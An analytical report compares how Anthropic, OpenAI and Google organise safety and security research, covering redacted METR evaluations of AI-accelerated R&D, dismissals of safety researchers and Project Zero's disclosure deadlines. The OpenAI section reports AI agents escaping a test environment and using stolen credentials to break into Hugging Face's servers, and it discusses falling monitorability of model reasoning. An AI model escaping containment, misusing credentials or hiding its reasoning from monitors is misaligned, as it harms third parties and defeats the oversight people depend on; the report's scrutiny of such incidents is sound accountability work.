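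The institute's stated goal is to tell the world what Anthropic is learning about the challenges of powerful AI as it builds the technology. Anthropic says the institute's advantage is access to information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess", and the institute promises to report "candidly" on what it learns. It also promises to listen to workers and industries facing displacement, and to let what it learns influence how the whole company acts.

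According to Perplexity's job advert, its institute protects the company's users. Anthropic's institute is supposed to serve the public, which is more ambitious and also riskier for the company. Its purpose is to reveal what only insiders can see, so it will sometimes find things the company would rather keep private. Anthropic did not explain in the announcement what would happen then. The company does let outsiders look at some of its work through a data-access pilot, a fellows programme and reviews such as the cryptographers' assessment of its lattice results.

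*When AI builds itself*, an early report from the institute, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that the company's engineers each produced about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The institute warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Tom's Hardware highlighted two other results. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. In a recurring test of making training code run faster, the speed-up rose from about three times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

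Nobody outside the company had audited these figures, and Anthropic published them days after filing to sell shares to the public. Rapid progress alarms regulators but attracts investors, so disclosing it did not clearly harm the company. Publishing the figures did allow outsiders to dispute them. In July the evaluation group METR published a note titled *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, presumably in reference to the eightfold figure.

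### The leaders and their fields

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, heads the institute and took the new title of Head of Public Benefit. The company named three other people as founding hires. Graham already led the Frontier Red Team when it published the Firefox results.

| Person | Background | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | Anthropic co-founder | Heads the institute |
| Matt Botvinick | Resident fellow at Yale Law School; formerly at Google DeepMind and a Princeton professor of neural computation | Leads work on AI and the rule of law |
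| Anton Korinek | Professor of economics at the University of Virginia, on leave | Leads a project on how AI could reshape the economy |
| Zoë Hitzig | Formerly studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI | Connects the economics work to model training |
| Logan Graham | Head of the Frontier Red Team | Leads the security research |

None of the founding hires was recruited for security. The security work stayed with Graham and researchers such as Evyatar Ben Asher, Keane Lucas, Nicholas Carlini, Newton Cheng and Daniel Freeman, who wrote the study of Claude's Firefox attack.

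Professors therefore have quite a different role at Anthropic than at Perplexity, where an academic security specialist directs the whole institute. Korinek runs one project within the economics team, and a co-founder runs the institute, so the protection that comes with research leave covers none of the security work. When Anthropic announced the hire, it did not say how long Korinek's leave would last, whether it was full time, or whether he would receive shares.

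Hitzig's job is the clearest route from the institute's research to Anthropic's models, but it is in economics. For security, the company has a separate Safeguards team that works to prevent misuse of its models. The Frontier Red Team can warn Safeguards about a new ability, but neither the Firefox papers nor the institute's founding announcement describes the red team as having the power to hold back a release.

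### Budget, board and publication

Anthropic expanded its Public Policy team on the same day and put it under a different head, Sarah Heck. That team promotes the company's positions on issues like export controls, energy prices, infrastructure and the transparency of AI models. The separation is sensible because an economist who measures job losses should not also have to persuade legislators to adopt the company's preferred response.

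In practice, research and policy work are harder to keep apart. The policy team's priorities include model safety and transparency, and the institute supplies evidence about both. In its article on *When AI builds itself*, Tom's Hardware reported the research figures alongside Anthropic's policy position that it would slow down or pause only if rival laboratories verifiably did the same.

Separating the institute from Public Policy also does not make it any more independent of Anthropic's management. In the founding announcement, the company did not give the institute its own budget, its own board or a right to publish without permission. The institute therefore depends on management for funding, and management can presumably reorganise it as easily as it merged the three original teams. The company also did not say whom Clark reports to, although as a co-founder with a senior title he presumably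 answers to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. A co-founder is harder to overrule than a director hired from outside, and he can take a worrying result straight to the people who decide on releases, but he also has a great deal to lose if a report damages the company's value.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an unusual body within Anthropic's governance, might protect the institute. Its trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and, under the arrangement the company described in 2023, can choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. But Anthropic did not give the Trust a role when it announced the institute. The trustees could still help indirectly by choosing directors who value the institute's work. A researcher whose paper was blocked would need a more direct remedy, such as a right to appeal to the trustees, and Anthropic did not announce one.

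### What the August risk report left out

The best outside test of Anthropic's candour concerns the company's *Risk Report* (2026), which the institute did not publish under its own name. Anthropic periodically publishes these reports on the risks from its models under its safety policy. The August 2026 report covers some of the same ground as *When AI builds itself*, including how far AI speeds up the company's research. It therefore shows how Anthropic as a whole handles information that only a developer has, which matters a good deal to an institute inside the company.

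METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed these reports. In its first review, in May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence came from a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and cited earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

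Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold at the point where AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, since faster progress leaves less time to notice and correct a dangerous model. In the public version of its August report, the company acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It added that it was less confident of this than before, SiliconANGLE reported.

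METR also read the private version of the report. The consultant Markus Brinsa compares it with the public version in a blog post, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

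The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it presented a close and uncertain call as a fairly firm no, on the one question where a yes would have triggered the company's own warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low. But it judged that the report had understated the acceleration and that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Readers who relied on the public version learned this only after 12 weeks.

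Anthropic was more forthcoming elsewhere in the same report, where it disclosed a failure it could probably have kept quiet. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company had failed for 11 months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous uses. The gap concerned known types of chemical and biological weapons, and the company revised its earlier risk rating for them.

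The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous without technically crossing a threshold, he expects the company to act as if it had. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a case should not count. The August report did include an updated threshold for automated research, so readers had to track changes to both the threshold and the estimate.

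### The redacted evidence

On the same day as its review, METR published a much larger study of the same subject, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic had given METR's evaluators benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR still got more access than it had expected.

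Most of the METR team concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR subjectively estimated that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

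Whether that crosses Anthropic's threshold depends on how one reads the policy. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study and was writing in a personal capacity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the policy as having two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must be plausibly attributable to AI. On this reading, AI need not account for the whole doubling, and Cotra thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met it, based on what it expected from future models.

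Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, to say whether its findings depended on the redacted information, and to freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

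The redactions matter because the public evidence is not strong enough to settle the question. It rests largely on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which is almost no change, to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. METR's evaluators chose a figure near two partly because of material readers cannot see, and admitted that readers had to rely on their judgement "much more than would be ideal".

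Some of the evidence that remained public was weak by comparison. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may also still have to wait for a training run.

In an earlier review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions while the company checked the text. However, they had seen only the internal version of the risk report. The study of research speed used much more sensitive data, which seems the most likely reason the two went differently.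 Outside evaluators may therefore have to choose between seeing more of a company's evidence and publishing more of what they see.

### The company's reason and its critics

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

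The argument has some force. Amodei had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and a company that believes AI is advancing too quickly has a safety reason not to publish instructions for speeding it up. Those secrets are also worth a great deal of money, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision came from caution and how much from competition. A flaw in Firefox takes weeks to repair, and after that there is little reason to keep it secret, but Anthropic has given no date for releasing METR's evidence.

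Outside reactions have been mixed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if the study could not have happened otherwise. He also suggested that the US Congress should obtain the full version, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company.

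In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has already asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted study and the missing information. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the company on 27 November, and Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. White (2026) called METR's findings serious and broadly agreed with them, but refused to provide either. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

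White also wrote that Anthropic greatly valued its work with the UK's AI Security Institute. Three months earlier, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute, presumably the same one.

Byrne (2026) replied to White the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His point about confidentiality is hard to answer, because Anthropic had already trusted METR's evaluators with the material and a committee that kept it private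 would not speed up any rival. The company might reasonably fear a leak, but White did not give that as a reason.

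## OpenAI's safety and security teams and their place in the company

OpenAI divides its security research among three teams overseen by a committee of the board, whereas Perplexity gathered its research into one institute. The safety systems team studies how to make models behave as intended and tests them for dangerous abilities. A product team supplies AI models for cyber defence to outside organisations under the name Daybreak. The internal security team protects the company and also does some of the same work as Perplexity's institute. OpenAI considers defending against prompt injection and monitoring agents part of its security work.

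| Body | Leadership | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Safety systems | Saachi Jain, named interim head in July 2026 | How to test models; it advises on releases |
| Daybreak product team | Leaders hired in June 2026 from the security industry | Presumably which defenders may use the cyber models, within company rules |
| Internal security | Dane Stuckey, chief information security officer in December 2025 | How to protect the company's systems and which flaws to repair first |
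| Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Whether to delay or stop a release |

Management is a layer between the safety staff and the committee. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and management accepts or rejects them. Only management or the board can hold back a model that a safety researcher has warned about.

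### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that month. Neither Perplexity nor Anthropic announced such a specific commitment when it launched its institute. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, and Sutskever's position as OpenAI's chief scientist gave it a voice in senior management.

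The promised 20% applied only to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the company was continually buying more. If the total grew fourfold, the team's share would fall to 5%.

In December 2023 the team published its first results, a paper on a method that might let humans supervise superintelligent models, according to Silicon UK. The researchers used a weak model to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans training a model smarter than themselves. In spring 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had belonged to the team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on safety for a time. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cites a report in The Information that both had allegedly leaked confidential information. It was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

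Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. Sutskever was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike was not, and wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership over the company's "core priorities" (Fortune, 2024) and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then closed the team, ten months after founding it, and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

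Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, from the following month, places these events in a pattern already seen at Meta and in Google's AI ethics team. In this pattern, executives lose enthusiasm for a safety team, commercial incentives take over and the team's funding shrinks. When employees object in public, the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation and announces that its work is now everyone's job. Three companies are too few to establish a rule. But neither a public promise of resources nor a leader in senior management saved the Superalignment team, because nobody outside management could enforce the promise.

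### The merger of safety and research

In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its safety staff again. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had headed safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Jain would fill in until the company found a successor. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a report in Wired.

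The main argument for merging is that safety researchers who work alongside a model's designers can object before training starts. A team that first sees a model when it is finished can recommend filters or a delay, but many of the model's properties depend on earlier choices about its design and training. One such property is monitorability, which is how well a developer can spot a model's dangerous plans by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. If a new design lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, nobody can recover the missing text afterwards.

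A month after the merger, OpenAI restricted its own development. Its models had reached the hacking ability it classes as "critical", and it had put its largest reinforcement learning run on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes Glaese as saying that the company had set requirements for safe development that vary with the level of risk. An executive who manages both the researchers and the safety staff can probably impose such rules faster than a separate department could. However, OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's servers, and the break-in may explain the restrictions better than the new reporting line does.

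The objection to merging is that the people whose work needs checking now help set the checkers' priorities. Suppose a large computing cluster is free for one week. The safety staff want to use it to find out why a new model has stopped explaining its reasoning, and the model's developers want it so they can finish on time. If the two groups have separate managers, the dispute goes to someone more senior, who then learns of the problem, but a shared manager can settle it alone, and the board may never hear of it.

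This worry has since arisen over monitorability. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by three former members of the safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions a drop in the monitorability of "Astra-class models". One of the three had worked to identify the cause. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and had probably made the important design choices before the merger, so the drop is not good evidence that the merger failed. But it does suggest that safety researchers who work near the designers do not always get their way.

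### A professor who can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee is supposed to correct managers who misjudge a risk. The board formed it in May 2024, the same month the Superalignment team closed. At first it could only make recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the four directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee led by Kolter, with three other members, and Altman was no longer on it. Together with the full board, it gained the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

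The committee gained importance in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure. Regulators in California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements with the company, according to SecurityWeek. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's remit goes well beyond existential threats. The article's examples range from AI that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot that damages its users' mental health.

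Kolter was still the chair in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced a new member. The committee belongs to the foundation's board but oversees safety and security practices at both the foundation and the company. It has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

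This formally gives Kolter more power over products than Ninghui Li is known to have at Perplexity or Jack Clark at Anthropic. But the committee relies on the company's leaders, whom it oversees, to brief it on the safety tests for major releases. It also works almost entirely in private. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents by the time of Сизов's report, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of the company's approach to safety after them. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether the committee has blocked several releases or approved them all.

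Like Li, Kolter has a university career to fall back on, but he also co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses and sells protection against attacks. If he still has a stake in it, he would have a conflict of interest whenever OpenAI considered buying such services. The foundation's September announcement doesn't mention any outside interests of Kolter's or how he handles them.

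It does address the conflicts of interest of the new member, Paul Christiano. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models for the US government. In that job, he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations. This seems the right way to handle the conflict, but it means a government agency can no longer use one of its leading experts for the work he knows best.

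Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI companies, including OpenAI, are not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He adds that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is hard to judge by that standard because so few of its decisions are public.

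### Where OpenAI finds its staff

OpenAI put a professor on its board, while Perplexity chose one to lead its research. Below board level, the people at OpenAI whose backgrounds are public mostly came from companies, government and nonprofits. Of the three people who wrote the letter on monitorability, Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI. The leaders of the cyber product team came from the security industry. In November 2026 OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former US Secretary of the Army, to advise on national and cyber security. The company supports academics mainly through grants and a fellowship.

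This is a sensible way to staff a product team. People from security companies know what customers need and how attackers behave, and they can do well without publishing papers. Former officials know how governments buy and use technology. But few such recruits have a permanent post with another employer, like the one Li kept at Purdue. None of the biographies in the letter mentions a university job, and OpenAI had dismissed all three writers by the time they wrote it.

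### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked the nonprofit METR to investigate independently. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

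News of the dismissals broke on 1 October. OpenAI's first statement accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation.

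The three replied on 8 October with their four-page letter, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. Their cases are quite different.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him, orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented, with policies "being developed in real time", and says he made every effort to follow the rules in place at the time.

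Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which she had received access to for recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages were mixed with her own in her inbox. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

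The letter also responds to two rumours. The three deny leaking the story that The Information published on 1 September about the technique behind Astra and the security concerns it raised. They point out that the story damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree limits on models that are hard to monitor. They also say that OpenAI never raised with them the allegations about a shared board-level memo.

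OpenAI responded the next day that there had been a "breach of trust" and that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the decision had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026) adds in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations or connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

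The main disagreement is over whether clear rules existed. OpenAI says they did, while the researchers describe an investigation in which people made up the procedures as they went along. Both accounts could be partly true, because a general confidentiality policy may be clear and still leave an employee unsure what to tell an outside investigator the company has invited in. Korbak might have followed the team's working habits and still broken the written policy.

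Much of this could be checked. Wang's request to the IT department should have left a record, METR has its side of the correspondence with Korbak, and Balesni's managers know what they approved. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details, such as employees' privacy or the sensitivity of the information, but it could still show the evidence to an independent investigator. Without such a review, outsiders have a detailed account from three people and a vague one from the company, and both sides have an obvious interest in the outcome.

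OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in February. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dismissed a senior safety executive after she opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Neither this case nor the alleged leaks of 2024 proves that the company punishes dissent. But cautious employees may say less even without proof, and the three researchers say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak.

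As a group, AI researchers have considerable power. One day after the news of the dismissals, International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) summarised an Axios report on researchers' growing influence over company policy. The most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and some criticise their employers in public. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI research. Dismissing that many people would badly damage the company, but it can easily dismiss one employee. Korbak says the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

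The letter makes three requests of OpenAI. The first is to keep a promise Altman made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The second is to avoid developments that make models even harder to monitor. The third is to support open discussion with outside safety organisations and set out clearly how employees may work with them. Clear written rules would take very little effort and would also protect the company, since an employee who broke them could hardly claim to have misunderstood them.

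The Safety and Security Committee may not be able to do much for the three, because its published powers cover safety practices and releases, not dismissals. Yet it needs candid information from people like Korbak, who worked on the problem with Astra's monitorability. If such people can lose their jobs without an independent hearing, the committee will have to rely more on what managers choose to tell it.

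### A security sprint instead of an institute

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. In November the company announced more outside testing of a different type, hiring commercial security firms to attack its defences.

The model for this was an earlier internal sprint, which OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes in some detail. The company declared a "code red" and brought together more than 250 people from its security, product and research departments. For the duration, the work took precedence over everything except critical business operations. AI agents did most of the routine work, in five steps:

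1. They compiled an inventory of the company's systems.
2. They scanned the systems for possible flaws and added existing reports.
3. They tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated environment, created for the test and then discarded.
4. They identified the team responsible for each confirmed flaw.
5. They wrote and tested a repair, and people reviewed the important changes before the repair went live.

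The staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. About 37% of all findings were duplicates, and the agents reproduced 19.5% in a running system. After that test, the false-positive rate was 0.81%, and the company had to withdraw 0.53% of the repairs. Follow-up checks found that some repairs engineers had accepted into the code had not reached every machine.

These efficiency figures are impressive, but outsiders can't use them to judge how secure OpenAI is. The company did not give the total number of findings, so 19.5% might mean 20 real flaws or 2,000. The other 80.5% were not necessarily false, because the agents could not always get a test to run properly. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to publish the account, which ends by inviting readers to apply for Daybreak and to use the company's security software.

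On 2 November OpenAI announced that it was preparing another sprint, this time with the security firm Cathedral. Cathedral's researchers will work with OpenAI's staff and use its models to look for weaknesses. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI also raised its rewards for outsiders who report flaws, to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical ones. Four days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026), it announced that a second firm, Hacktron, would test the connections between OpenAI's systems and other companies' services.

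For users, a big advantage of a sprint over an institute is that the people who can fix a flaw are already taking part, and management has told them to prioritise fixing it. Outside firms also bring methods the company's staff may not have thought of, and they can lose the company as a client without losing all their income.

Outside security firms would still like to be hired again. In OpenAI's announcement, Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, praises the company for "setting an important example". Security firms usually need a client's permission to publish what they find, so a sprint is likely to produce fewer public findings than even a cautious institute. Sprints are also easier for management to end. It had to close the Superalignment team and explain the decision, but it can end a series of sprints by not arranging another.

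Sprints are best suited to flaws that someone can repair in days, such as a server with the wrong permissions. OpenAI turned its first sprint into a permanent operation called the Defense Factory, which should catch new flaws of the same sort. But no single repair removes prompt injection, and research like Perplexity's BrowseSafe++, which drew on a year of data, needs staff whose jobs outlast a sprint.

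## Google's Project Zero and the review of papers at Google DeepMind

Google has had a permanent team of security researchers, Project Zero, since July 2014. The team looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including Google's own, and reveals each one on a date set by a public rule. Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, also does security research, but its managers decide whether each paper can be published. This makes it possible to compare a fixed rule with managers' discretion under the same owner.

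### The 90-day deadline

Evans (2014), in *Announcing Project Zero*, wrote that the project grew out of part-time work by some Google employees on the security of the wider internet. Their discoveries included Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed secrets on many of the web's encrypted servers, and this success led Google to create a full team. Evans wanted everyone to be able to use the web without fear of criminals or state-sponsored hackers. That mandate is broader than the one Perplexity describes for its institute, which is to protect the company's own customers.

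The deadline came from frustration with vendors, the companies and open-source projects responsible for the software. Google Project Zero (2019) explains in its public FAQ that its researchers had let vendors choose when a flaw became public for over a decade. Many flaws took more than six months to fix, and some were never fixed.

From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero followed what it called a "90+30" rule. It sent the vendor a detailed technical report, and the vendor had 90 days to release a repair. If the vendor did so, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the repair. If not, it published on day 90. A vendor could get a short extension if it committed to releasing a repair within 14 days after the deadline, because its monthly update might be due then. If a vendor refused to repair a flaw, Project Zero treated it as an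 ordinary bug and published the details without a waiting period.

In July 2025 the team began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it published the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) explains that Project Zero did this because a repair often has to pass through several companies. A chip maker may repair its driver, for instance, but users remain exposed until the phone makers that use the chip include the new version in their own updates. The early announcements allowed phone makers to watch for the repair. Willis expected them to bring some vendors unwelcome attention, but not to help attackers, since they contained no technical details. Project Zero has kept the practice.

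On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced the rest of its disclosure rule with a "Full 90" policy, under which it publishes the details of a vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, regardless of when it is fixed (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

| Vendor releases a repair on | Details public under 90+30 | Full 90 (now) | Full 60 (from 2 February 2027) | Full 30 (from 3 January 2028) |
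|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 90 | Day 120 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 100, with an agreed extension | Day 120 at the latest | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

For now, the change is stricter only for slow vendors. If a vendor fixes a flaw in fewer than 60 days, the details come out later than under the old rule.

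Silvanovich attributes the change to AI, which helps attackers find flaws much faster and so makes them more likely to know about a flaw before it is reported. They can also work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, and in Silvanovich's view the extra 30 days had come to create "a false sense of secrecy". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) likewise found that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation, although this evidence also comes from Google.

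Project Zero's workload had grown too. It was finding several flaws a week in software where it had once found a few a year, and it no longer had time to negotiate with vendors over extensions or whether a repair was complete, neither of which affects the date under the new rule.

### Google's own record

By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them without a fix. It therefore reports that vendors met the deadline in 95.5% of cases, counting fixes made during a 14-day extension as on time. Extensions became available in February 2015. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 within the extra 14. Project Zero has now ended the extension.

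On 3 November 2026, *Reporting Transparency*, Google Project Zero's public log of its reports, contained 107 reports from that year. Vendors had dealt with 57 of them, 54 of those within 90 days. Six were overdue, and the other 44 had not yet reached their deadline.

Google took more than 90 days on six of the 11 reports about its own products that had been closed or had passed the deadline, compared with three of 52 for all other vendors combined. These numbers are small. Five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's Android system or its Pixel phones, and three of those five had gone unfixed for more than seven months. By contrast, Google repaired three flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in its Chrome browser, within 58 days.

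Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* shows a similar pattern for the previous year. Three flaws in the BigWave component took about 200 days to repair, the longest times in that log. The log lists no outside vendor for BigWave or Google's other products. Meta took 148 days to repair one flaw, and Microsoft took between 92 and 103 days each for several.

This record is good evidence that Project Zero treats Google like other vendors, even though Google's performance differs from theirs. A communications department would probably not have chosen to publish it. According to the FAQ, Google also gets no early warning when Project Zero finds a flaw in another company's software that Google uses. The FAQ acknowledges that it can be "a little awkward at the office sometimes" to restrict these reports to the team and a few engineers who work with it part time.

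Critics can still reasonably object that Google benefits when its researchers damage confidence in competitors' products. In the readers' comments under Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the reply was that half of the flaws then listed were in Google products. That no longer holds in the 2026 log, where 44 of the 107 reports concern Apple's software and 14 concern Google's. There may be good technical reasons for this, such as a productive new method for finding flaws in image-handling code, the subject of many of the Apple reports. But the disclosure deadline only determines when a flaw becomes public, and no public rule governs which products Project Zero chooses to examine.

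### Whether deadlines endanger users

Vendors have long objected that publishing a flaw before it is fixed exposes users to attackers who would not otherwise have known about it. Project Zero replies in the FAQ that such disclosure has a "neutral short-term effect on attacker capability". A report usually covers only one of several flaws that an attacker must combine to take over a device, and people skilled enough to complete the attack can usually find flaws of their own. Attackers also often discover or buy the same flaws that researchers report, so secrecy protects users less than vendors suppose.

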